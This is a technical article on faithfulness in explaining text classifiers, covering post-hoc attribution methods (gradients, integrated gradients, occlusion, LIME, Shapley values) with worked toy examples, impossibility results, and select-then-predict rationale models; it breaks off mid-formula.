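# Explaining text classifiers: post-hoc methods, models faithful by construction, and how faithfulness is measured

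## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

A text classifier is a computer model that reads a text and assigns a probability to each label in a fixed set. A spam filter is one example. Suppose a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative receives the review "This movie is great. I love it.", an example from *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2022), a survey of explanation methods in natural language processing. The classifier first splits the review into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or pieces of words. It turns each token into a row of numbers, combines the numbers through many layers of arithmetic, and produces two probabilities that sum to one, say 0.98 for positive and 0.02 for negative. The more probable label is the prediction. People call such a model a black box because its prediction depends on millions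 of learned numbers, and nobody can find the reason for the prediction by reading them.

An explanation is supposed to give the reason for a classifier's output. For text, it is often an attribution, a list of scores for how much each token mattered to the output. Software usually displays the scores as a heat-map, which might show "great" and "love" in deep colour and "movie" in pale colour. A rationale is a cruder explanation that only selects a subset of the tokens, here "great" and "love", without scoring them.

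Developers can explain a classifier in two ways. They can train it without regard to explanation and then apply a separate, post-hoc method to the finished model, such as masking the word "great" and measuring how much the probability of the positive label falls. Or they can design the model so that the explanation is a step in its own computation. For example, one component might select a few tokens and a second might classify from those tokens alone, so the second never receives the tokens that the first left out. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, attribute the split to different beliefs. One camp believes that only models designed for explanation can be explained. The other believes that black boxes can be explained too, though it may be hard, and that methods for them will be more widely useful because industry prefers general-purpose,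 off-the-shelf models and thinks about explanation later. Both camps need their explanations to be true of the model.

### Faithful and plausible

The usual definition of faithfulness comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, where "reasoning" means whatever computation leads from the text to the label. It is plausible if people find it convincing. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) had already drawn this distinction, separating descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their form allows, from persuasive ones, which match it less closely to suit the user.

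Faithfulness and plausibility can occur separately, and Lyu and colleagues give the extreme cases. A printout of all the model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation that convinces nobody. If we instead asked people which words would sway them and presented their answer as the explanation of the model, they would find it entirely convincing, though it would have nothing to do with the model. Developers have done something close to this by training text generators on explanations that people wrote, then using the generators to justify a model's outputs. The training rewards text that sounds like a human reason, without checking it against the model's computation.

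In ordinary cases, it is harder to tell whether an explanation is faithful. Suppose a heat-map of a film review highlights "the" and "a" most strongly and leaves "awesome" pale. The explanation may be wrong, or the classifier may have learned an accidental link between these words and the labels in its training data, in which case the heat-map is accurate. Models do rely on things that no person would. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained a model to answer multiple-choice reading questions with 65.7% accuracy, then replaced every question with an empty string. The model still chose the same answer as before on 64.0% of the items, and for most of these its confidence fell by less than 0.1. A faithful explanation of those answers would give the question little weight, even though a human reader would find that explanation absurd.

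An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasons. If that explanation is convincing but false, it is worse than none. United States law already requires something like faithfulness in consumer credit. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that a lender who refuses credit must state the principal reasons, and that under the official interpretation of the rule the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The rule is partly meant to discourage discrimination, and a lender who could give an innocuous reason in place of the real one would defeat that purpose.

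### Three assumptions behind the tests

Researchers cannot directly test whether an explanation is faithful, because they would have to compare it with the model's reasoning, and they have no legible account of that reasoning. They have therefore tested for properties that they expect a faithful explanation to have. Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed these tests and identified three underlying assumptions, which they set out without endorsing.

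The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The claim that the same reasoning yields the same predictions is hard to dispute, but the converse is less plausible. The first claim implies that an explanation that can itself make predictions, such as a small decision tree fitted to the classifier's outputs, is unfaithful wherever its predictions differ from the classifier's. Researchers call the rate of agreement fidelity. When an explanation cannot make predictions, they sometimes ask people to guess the model's output from the text and the explanation, which is called forward simulation.

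The converse assumption is that models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. It supports a different test, which rejects any method that gives different explanations for two models with identical outputs. Lyu and colleagues think this assumption is false, since different sorting algorithms return the same list by different steps. Neural networks provide examples too. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studied networks trained to add numbers as on a clock face, where 8 + 6 makes 2, and found that networks with similar structures can learn different algorithms for it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) re-examined both kinds of network and concluded that they carry out the same abstract algorithm despite their low-level differences. Whether two models "reason in the same way" therefore depends on how much detail is used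 to describe them, which the assumption does not specify.

A more practical problem with text classifiers is that we can only check whether two models make "the same predictions" on the texts somebody has tried. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of a classifier built on BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test items, and any two agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. But on sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. So a method that gave two of these copies different explanations for the same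 ordinary item might well have been right.

The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives very different heat-maps for two near-identical reviews that the model labels the same way. Researchers have used this criterion to challenge several popular methods, typically by replacing a few words with synonyms until the heat-map changes but the label does not.

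Ju and colleagues object that the model's reasoning may have changed along with the heat-map. An unchanged label does not rule this out, since with only two labels, a model that reasoned at random would still repeat its label half the time. To see what a model based its label on without relying on an attribution method, they trained one that first selects about 20% of a film review's words and then classifies the review from those words alone. They then searched for rewordings that kept the meaning and the predicted label but changed which words the model selected. With 10% of the words changed, 31.8% of the reviews had a rewording for which the model selected an entirely different set of words, even when synonyms counted as the same word. With 20% changed, 50.5% did. These are worst cases from a deliberate search, so they do not measure how often reasoning changes under an ordinary paraphrase.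 But attacks on attribution methods are also deliberate searches, so the objection holds against them. Text adds a further difficulty because every edit replaces one word with another, whereas a pixel can be changed imperceptibly.

The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more to the model's reasoning than others, and that their contributions are independent of each other. A heat-map can be faithful only if this or a similar assumption holds, because it gives each token a single score and cannot represent combinations of tokens. The assumption also justifies erasure tests, which delete the supposedly important tokens and check that the output changes. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are the standard measures of this kind.

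The weakness of scoring each token separately is the assumption that tokens contribute independently to the prediction. The word "favorite" is praise on its own, but not in the phrase "used to be my favorite". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives an example from fact-checking, where the model compares a claim with a piece of evidence. The name "Rodney" occurs in both, and the match between the two occurrences supports the verdict. Separate scores for single tokens cannot express that match.

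Faithfulness also has mathematical limits. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, under a broad class of attribution methods, two models can receive the same scores for an input even though, close to that input, increasing a feature raises one model's output and lowers the other's. Someone with only the scores could do no better than guess which model was which. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated, as words in a review often are.

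### Why people cannot be the judges

All three assumptions have flaws, but Jacovi and Goldberg rule out asking people whether an explanation is good as an alternative. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human ratings measure plausibility instead. Herman had worried that, because users trust explanations that fit their expectations, methods that score well with users would be published and then imitated, and the field would drift towards pleasing users without anyone intending it.

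The same objection applies to human annotations of the important words, though perhaps not completely. Ju and colleagues accept that some agreement with annotators is informative, because many attribution methods don't use the annotations, so any resemblance must come from the model. But disagreement shows nothing, so a score against annotations does not measure faithfulness.

Tests of faithfulness should also leave out gold labels, the correct answers that people have assigned to the texts, because a method has to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. Using gold labels means judging explanations partly by what the model should have done, which moves the test back towards measuring plausibility.

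The least obvious exclusion is user performance, since many explanations exist to help people work with a model. Sun treats this as a separate quality, utility, alongside faithfulness and plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg show why it has to be separate with an invented system that displays a heat-map over the text. The heat-map marks random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users make better decisions because they accept the label when they see "great" highlighted and grow suspicious when they see a highlighted comma. Yet the marks are random and contain no information about which tokens the classifier used. A real system could not detect its own errors so reliably, but it would not have to, because any correlation between how sensible the explanations look and how often the model is right will raise user performance to some degree.

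The same invention is also a problem for forward simulation. If there are only two labels, a person who can judge the review unaided and sees punctuation highlighted can infer that the classifier chose the opposite label to theirs. They will then predict its output correctly from a heat-map that is pure noise. Lyu and colleagues use the term label leakage for explanations that reveal the model's output but not the reasons for it. One remedy is to test people's predictions on different texts. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, where random marks on the original review ought to be of little help.

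### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Explanations of finished models are hard to check, and one response is to stop producing them. Rudin (2018) argues for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which is mainly about criminal justice and medicine. Her central argument is that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would equal the original model and make that model unnecessary. Every such explanation is therefore wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which cases fall in that 10% has no reason to trust it for any of them.

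Even an explanation that matches a model's outputs can be unfaithful. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation that says "predicted to be arrested because they are black" could reproduce the predictions quite well while naming a factor the model never used. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made roughly this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts, when it fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Such an inference relies on the doubtful half of the model assumption, that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way.

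Rudin proposes instead using models simple enough to be their own explanation. One such model predicts rearrest from three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, it did about as well as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, and suggests that the law might forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

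It is unclear how far this applies to text. Rudin's evidence on accuracy is strongest for structured data whose features already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. The tokens of a review are not features of this kind, and nobody classifies reviews competitively with three rules. Lyu and colleagues report mixed results for language, with several studies finding that the more interpretable model was less accurate and others finding that explanations improved performance. The interpretable models available for text are mostly neural networks with one part constrained, and Madsen and colleagues stress that the other parts remain opaque.

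Jacovi and Goldberg address this gap in their reply to Rudin. They say that "inherently interpretable" is a claim about a model, and that somebody has to verify it. Their example is attention weights, the numbers some networks use to weigh tokens against one another. Researchers had accepted these weights as a built-in explanation until several studies in 2019 cast doubt on them. Jacovi and Goldberg want explanations from such models to face the same tests as post-hoc ones. Their objection does not affect Rudin's three rules, since anyone can follow them from input to output and nothing is left to verify. It does apply to a neural text classifier whose designer has made one component interpretable and claims that the whole model is.

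### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg agree with Rudin that an explanation simplifies, so it loses information and will deviate from what the model did for some inputs. Rudin concludes that we should give up explaining black boxes, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that it is wrong to ask simply whether an explanation is faithful or not. By 2020 it was common for a paper to take an explanation method, construct a case in which one of the three assumptions failed, and declare the method unfaithful. Since any approximation fails on some inputs, researchers could keep writing such papers indefinitely without showing anyone which methods to use. Passing a test doesn't settle the question either. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) observes that when an explanation written in prose passes, it may only mean that nobody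 has yet found the edit that exposes an inconsistency.

Jacovi and Goldberg ask instead for measures that can show when a method is faithful enough to be useful. They suggest that the degree of faithfulness might vary by model and task, so that a method could be adequate for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering. It might also vary across regions of the input space, down to single texts. This second kind of variation, if someone could measure it, would answer Rudin's 90% argument, which relies on the user not knowing which 10% of the explanations are wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg do not say how to measure it, and they leave the formal definition to the field as an open challenge.

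Later authors have accepted the idea that faithfulness comes in degrees more readily than they have worked out its details. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view outright. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls the framework compelling but short on operational detail. Its own test is also graded, since it measures how much an explanation improves an observer's predictions.

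Shanklin and colleagues think that the accuracy of an explanation can't be measured until it is clear what the explanation claims, which an attribution or a rationale does not specify. Suppose that the rationale for the review at the beginning is "great", and that either "great" or "love" is enough to make the classifier answer positive. The rationale is true if it means that "great" suffices for the label, but false if it means that the label depends on "great", because the classifier would still answer positive from "love" without it. Shanklin and colleagues prove that standard measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders for reasons of this kind. In their view, this happens because each measure makes a different claim precise, and the choice of measure has to depend on what the explanation is for.

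## How gradient saliency, occlusion and LIME work, and what they approximate

Post-hoc attribution methods all produce one score per token, but they change the text in different ways to compute it. Two methods can therefore score the same token differently without either being wrong. A classifier small enough to work through by hand shows how.

Take the review "superb brilliant film", and suppose that the probability of the positive label is

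$$p = 0.1 + 0.8(a + b - ab),$$

where a is 1 if "superb" is present and 0 if it is absent, and b does the same for "brilliant". The word "film" plays no part. With neither word of praise, p is 0.1. With either one or both, a + b − ab equals 1 and p is 0.9. So one word of praise is enough, and a second adds nothing.

### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when the input changes slightly. A word cannot change slightly, but the row of numbers that stands for it inside the classifier, called its embedding, can. Write F for the probability of the predicted label and e_i for the embedding of token i. One forward pass through the network computes F, and one backward pass computes its derivative with respect to every number in every embedding. That leaves each token with a row of derivatives, often several hundred of them. Gradient saliency reduces the row to a single score,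 commonly its length:

$$s_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert.$$

A length is never negative, so this score shows how sensitive the output is to the token but not in which direction. Input-times-gradient keeps the direction. It multiplies each derivative by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products:

$$s_i = \sum_k e_{ik}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial e_{ik}}.$$

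The result estimates how much F would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero and F kept changing at its current rate. The estimate is exact for a linear model, but in a neural network the rate usually changes as the embedding shrinks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, note that practitioners debug linear models by multiplying coefficients by feature values, and that multiplying gradients by inputs is the natural analogue for a neural network.

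In the small classifier, we can let a and b vary continuously between 0 and 1. The derivative of p with respect to a is 0.8(1 − b), which is 0 because b is 1. The derivative with respect to b is 0 for the same reason. Both words therefore score 0, with or without multiplying the gradient by the input. Sundararajan and colleagues describe the general problem. The output can rise steeply as a feature changes, then flatten before the feature reaches its actual value, so the gradient there is zero even though the feature made a large difference.

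### Integrated gradients

To get around the flat region, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients. The method starts from a baseline x′, an input meant to contain no signal, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. It averages the gradient along the line and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

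Adding up the results for all the numbers in a token's embedding gives the token's score.

For the small classifier, the baseline can be an empty text, with a and b both 0. The method raises a and b together from 0 to 1. When both equal α, the derivative for "superb" is 0.8(1 − α), which falls steadily from 0.8 to 0 and averages 0.4. "Superb" therefore scores 0.4, as does "brilliant". The scores add up to 0.8, the difference between the classifier's output of 0.9 for the full review and 0.1 for the empty one. Integrated gradients scores always add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, a property called completeness.

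In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the right total and taking more steps if they don't. On a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, the method picked out "how many" as a sign of a numeric answer, which is sensible, and "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, which must be an accident of the training data.

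Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy a short list of axioms. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that others have found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and give four characterisations of their own.

### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one token, runs the classifier again and records the fall in probability:

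$$s_i = F(x) - F(x \text{ without token } i).$$

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the model. It takes one run per token plus one for the intact text, so a review of 200 tokens takes 201 runs. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied the idea to words, phrases, single dimensions of an embedding and hidden units. It also used negative scores, which occur when removing a word improves the decision, to find words that influenced the model but should not have. According to *Sequential Interpretability* (2020), that work scored importance as the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label, averaged over a whole corpus. This average describes the model's overall behavior, which may differ from its behavior on a single text.

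Removing "superb" leaves the small classifier's output at 0.9, because "brilliant" remains. Removing only "brilliant" also leaves it at 0.9, so both words score 0. These scores are accurate in the sense that either word alone is enough to produce 0.9. But "film" also scores 0, so the scores don't distinguish a word that has a substitute from a word that the classifier ignores. Removing words in pairs would reveal the redundancy here. However, a review of 200 tokens has 19,900 pairs, and three or more words may be interchangeable, in which case removing two would not be enough.

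### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, as a way to explain any classifier that one can run. LIME makes thousands of copies of the text, removes many words at a time, and records the classifier's output for each copy. It then fits a linear model to the results, and the coefficients of that linear model are the explanation.

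Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the standard software does. Suppose the text has d distinct words. For each damaged copy, the software draws a number s between 1 and d, with every number equally likely, then chooses s words at random and deletes every occurrence of them. A row of ones and zeros, the mask z, records which words remain. By default there are 5,000 copies. Each receives a proximity weight that depends only on the share of words deleted:

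$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\big(1 - \sqrt{1 - s/d}\,\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

The parameter ν, called the bandwidth, is 0.25 by default. A copy that has lost a tenth of its words then has a weight of 0.98, one that has lost half has 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths has 0.02. The software finds the coefficients β that minimise the weighted squared error over all the copies,

$$\sum_i \pi_i\Big(F(x_i) - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2,$$

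with a small penalty on large coefficients. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues first select a fixed number of words with the lasso, a regression that sets most coefficients to zero, and fit only those.

LIME is less local than its name implies. Since every s is equally likely, the average copy has lost about half its words, and the weights only partly correct for this.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier they had trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME attributed one of its predictions to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

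For the small classifier, we can fit the line to every possible mask, weighting them all equally. Since "film" makes no difference, there are only four cases. The average output is 0.9 when "superb" is present and 0.5 when it is absent, so its coefficient is 0.4. The coefficient for "brilliant" is also 0.4, and the fitted line is 0.3 + 0.4a + 0.4b.

| Words of praise kept | Classifier | Fitted line |
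|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| "superb" only | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| "brilliant" only | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| both | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The line is wrong by 0.2 on every mask, and for the intact review it gives a probability greater than 1. A better fitting procedure would not help. On any straight line, the values for "neither" and "both" add up to the same total as the two values for one word alone, but for the classifier the totals are 1.0 and 1.8. The sizes of the line's errors on the four masks must therefore add up to at least 0.8, or 0.2 per mask when spread evenly. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring the fit on the damaged copies and showing it to the user, which would be a useful warning here.

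LIME's default sampling and weights produce different coefficients again. The formulas that Mardaoui and Garreau derive give about 0.33 each for "superb" and "brilliant" and about 0.14 for "film", although the classifier ignores "film". They also found that LIME behaves well on simple models. If the output depends only on the presence of one word, that word gets 1 and the others get 0. But when the output depends on a combination of words, irrelevant words also get nonzero coefficients. With a large bandwidth, these shrink in proportion to the length of the text, but a three-word review is too short to make them negligible.

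### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players. Applied to text, they add the words back one at a time and credit each word with the change in output when it arrives, averaged over every order of arrival. If v(J) is the output when only the words in J are present, the score of word i among d words is

$$\Phi_i = \sum_{J \not\ni i} \frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(J \cup \{i\}) - v(J)\big).$$

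"Superb" raises p by 0.8 in the half of the orders where it is added before "brilliant", and leaves p unchanged in the rest. Its score is the average, 0.4, and "brilliant" gets the same score. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used method SHAP on these values, after proving that only one attribution in a class of additive attributions satisfies a set of desirable properties.

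Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the output for every subset of words, which is about 10^60 runs for 200 words. Software therefore samples word orders, and even one order takes as many runs as there are words. Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on the small classifier partly because its two words play identical roles. The two methods differ in an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, where the output is the smaller of two numbers that rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the first number, while Shapley values split it equally. The researchers call the choice between the two results "somewhat subjective".

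### Why the answers differ

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) describes each of these methods as approximating the classifier with a linear function. The methods differ in the neighbourhood of inputs over which the approximation should hold and in how they measure its error. Gradient saliency and integrated gradients fit the linear function to the classifier's gradients. Gradient saliency uses inputs an infinitesimal distance from the original, while integrated gradients uses scaled-down copies of the whole input, all the way to zero. Occlusion, LIME and the SHAP variant of LIME fit the linear function to the classifier's outputs. Occlusion uses texts with one word changed, LIME uses texts with many words missing, and the SHAP variant uses the same kind of texts as LIME but weights them differently.

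| Method | What the score measures | Cost for 200 tokens | "superb" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, input-times-gradient | rate of change at the intact text | one forward and one backward pass | 0 |
| Occlusion | effect of removing this token alone | 201 runs | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | share of the change from the baseline, along a straight line | 20–300 gradient computations | 0.4 |
| LIME, all masks, unweighted | slope of the best line over damaged texts | 5,000 runs by default (sampled masks) | 0.4 |
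| Shapley values | average effect of adding the token, over all orders | about 10^60 runs; 200 per sampled order | 0.4 |

The zeros describe the classifier's behaviour on inputs close to the full review, where the other word of praise always keeps the probability high. The score of 0.4 is an average over inputs where the other word is partly or wholly missing. Both scores are correct for the inputs they describe, but it would be wrong to read 0 as "the classifier ignores this word" or 0.4 as "the probability would fall by 0.4 without it".

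Han and colleagues prove that if a linear function cannot reproduce the classifier exactly, any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood fits badly in some other, whatever method produced it. They tested this on a network that predicts life expectancy from national statistics. When they set unimportant features to zero, occlusion, LIME and integrated gradients did best at identifying those features. When they added random noise instead, plain and smoothed gradients did best. A test that erases features therefore favours methods built on erasure, which matters for the erasure measures used on text.

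For inputs that are either present or absent, Han and colleagues recommend occlusion, LIME or SHAP. They consider gradient methods invalid for these inputs, which have no values between 0 and 1 for a gradient to describe. Text fits this case only if deletion is the only change of interest. Replacing a word with any other word in the vocabulary allows a wider range of changes, and Han and colleagues found that none of the eight methods they studied was suited to it.

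### Choices that change the scores

Even after choosing a method, a user has settings to choose, and some of them have no obviously right value.

Integrated gradients needs a baseline input. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture, which is a valid input that shows nothing. For text, they use all-zero embeddings, and concede that no text corresponds to them. They justify this choice by saying that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so an embedding of zero represents a word with no importance. But the classifier was never trained on that input, and its output there may not be neutral. Suppose the small classifier treated the baseline as if both dials stood at 0.5. It would start from a probability of 0.7, and each word would score 0.1 instead of 0.4. The scores would still add up correctly, so the recommended check would not catch the problem.

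Occlusion has a similar problem when software replaces a word with a mask symbol instead of deleting it. If the small classifier lowered its probability by 0.1 whenever the input contained the symbol, all three words would score 0.1, including "film". Sundararajan and colleagues warned of this kind of effect, where an output may drop simply because the altered input is unlike anything in the network's training data.

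Changing LIME's bandwidth can reverse whether a word appears to support a label. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to set the bandwidth, and give an example in which the word "came" counts against the label at 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) proves that, in a version of LIME for tabular data, changing one parameter can make important features disappear from the explanation.

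LIME's explanations also depend on the number of damaged copies. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, explained the same documents with between 1,000 and 7,000 copies and compared the results with those from the default 5,000. Average similarity to the default explanation was 82% and 84% on two datasets and 71.5% on IMDB film reviews. Similarity was lower for longer documents, as one would expect, since they have more words to score from the same number of copies. On pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens, *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) found that explanations from 5,000 copies changed from run to run. Stable explanations needed about 50,000 copies, which raised the time per report from seconds to minutes. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's coefficients converge as the number of copies grows, but the number their proof requires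 grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so it is little help in choosing how many copies to use.

LIME's explanations vary between runs because it draws its masks at random. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that fixing the random seed, the number that determines the draws, removes this variation. The explanation becomes repeatable but no more accurate, because a different seed would have produced a different explanation that is just as likely to be right.

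Explanations can also vary with the random seed used to train the classifier. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 copies of a classifier per dataset with different seeds and kept those that were equally accurate. They explained them with layer-wise relevance propagation, a deterministic method that passes the output back through the network layer by layer. In one task, every sentence contained either "John" or "James", and the name decided the label. The copies' explanations were almost identical. Another task replaced "James" with a random word, so only the absence of "John" identified the second class. For that class, the average correlation between one copy's explanation and the mean of the others fell to around 0.7. An attribution can only score words that are present, so it cannot highlight a missing one.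 As with the BERT copies that McCoy and colleagues trained, such disagreement need not be a fault in the explanation method.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even with well-chosen settings, the scores may leave a user guessing how the model behaves close to the input, as mentioned earlier. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, *PNAS*, 2024) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. It is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of its scores for each model. The proof also requires the class of possible models to be moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily satisfy. Roughly, this means that what a model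 does close to the input must not determine what it does further away.

Suppose a user applies a rule to the scores to decide whether slightly increasing some feature would raise the output. The theorem implies that, in the worst case, the rule's accuracy when the true answer is yes and its accuracy when the true answer is no add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin toss. This is because completeness ties the scores to the total change in output between the baseline and the input. A model can have any slope near the input and make up the difference elsewhere, ending with the same scores. Similar results hold for deciding whether a model relies on a spurious feature and for recourse, which means telling a person what to change to get a different decision.

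The theorems are about inputs that vary continuously, and the paper's experiments use tables and images, but we can produce the same effect with deleted words by changing the small classifier. Suppose a second classifier requires both words of praise, with p = 0.1 + 0.8ab, and a third gives each word half the credit, with p = 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.4b. All three classifiers give "superb brilliant film" a probability of 0.9 and an empty text 0.1. For all three, integrated gradients, Shapley values and the unweighted LIME fit give "superb" and "brilliant" 0.4 each. Yet when "superb" is deleted, the probability stays at 0.9 in the first classifier, falls to 0.1 in the second and falls to 0.5 in the third, so we can't predict the effect of the deletion from the scores.

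Occlusion does distinguish the three, with scores of 0, 0.8 and 0.4, because it directly measures the quantity in question. This is close to what Bilodeau and colleagues suggest, which is that users first state concretely what they want to know, then run the model repeatedly on inputs that bear on it. For example, to find out whether the label depends on "superb", one runs the classifier on "brilliant film". They show that this direct approach can outperform more complicated attribution methods. The drawback is that each new question needs new runs, whereas heat-maps appealed partly because users could seemingly answer many questions from just one.

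Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them, and a non-zero gradient does show which way the output moves very close to the input. But *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) shows that this may be of little use. The paper defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone left open. For differentiable functions in general, a gradient rules out no such pattern. Even if the function is a straight line with tiny wiggles added, the slope at one point may come from a wiggle. The results are for tabular data, but the problem is if anything worse for text, because the nearest other review is always some distance away and the points in between are not reviews.

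Günther and colleagues also prove that gradients become informative when their size and rate of change are limited. SHAP, which is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, becomes informative once the depth is limited. An explanation is therefore more useful with some guarantee of how simple or stable the model is. Developers of large text classifiers can rarely give such a guarantee.

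However, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for separate features cannot represent even some very simple functions in which a single group of features is correlated, and proposes scoring groups instead. In "superb brilliant film", the two praise words would then share one score of 0.8, which is how much the probability falls when both are deleted. The probability falls by the same amount in all three classifiers, so the group score is correct but doesn't show whether one word would have been enough.

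## Models that classify from a selected extract only

Occlusion gave "superb" and "film" the same score of 0 in the small classifier, although the classifier uses "superb" and ignores "film". A select-then-predict model removes this kind of doubt about which words are used by having a selector pick a rationale from the text and a predictor classify from that rationale alone.

The selector is hard to train because the training data normally contain only texts and labels, with no record of which words to select. The selector therefore has to learn from how well the predictor classifies the extracts.

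### Training the two parts together

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, were the first to build such a model for text from two neural networks, a selector and a predictor. The selector reads all the words and gives each one a probability of selection. The model then samples a mask z of ones and zeros from these probabilities and passes only the words marked 1 to the predictor. In the simpler version, the draws for different words are independent. A second version makes each draw depend on the earlier ones, so the selector can learn to pick phrases.

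Lei and colleagues tried the method on beer reviews, where the target y is a star rating rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If ŷ is the predictor's output, the cost of a mask is

$$\text{cost}(z) = (\hat{y} - y)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|.$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second adds λ₁ for every selected word, because otherwise the selector could select the whole text and the model would be an ordinary classifier. The third adds λ₂ wherever the mask switches between selected and unselected, which discourages fragmented selections. In "superb brilliant film", selecting "superb brilliant" adds a penalty of 2λ₁ + λ₂, while selecting "superb" and "film" adds 2λ₁ + 2λ₂.

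Since the mask is random, training minimises the expected cost, the average over all masks weighted by their probabilities. Nobody can compute that average directly. A beer review has about 145 words, which allows roughly 4 × 10^43 masks. Training cannot pass a gradient through a drawn mask either, because a word is wholly in or wholly out. Lei and colleagues used an identity from reinforcement learning, in a method known as REINFORCE:

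$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(z)] = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{cost}(z)\,\frac{\partial \log p(z \mid x)}{\partial\theta}\right],$$

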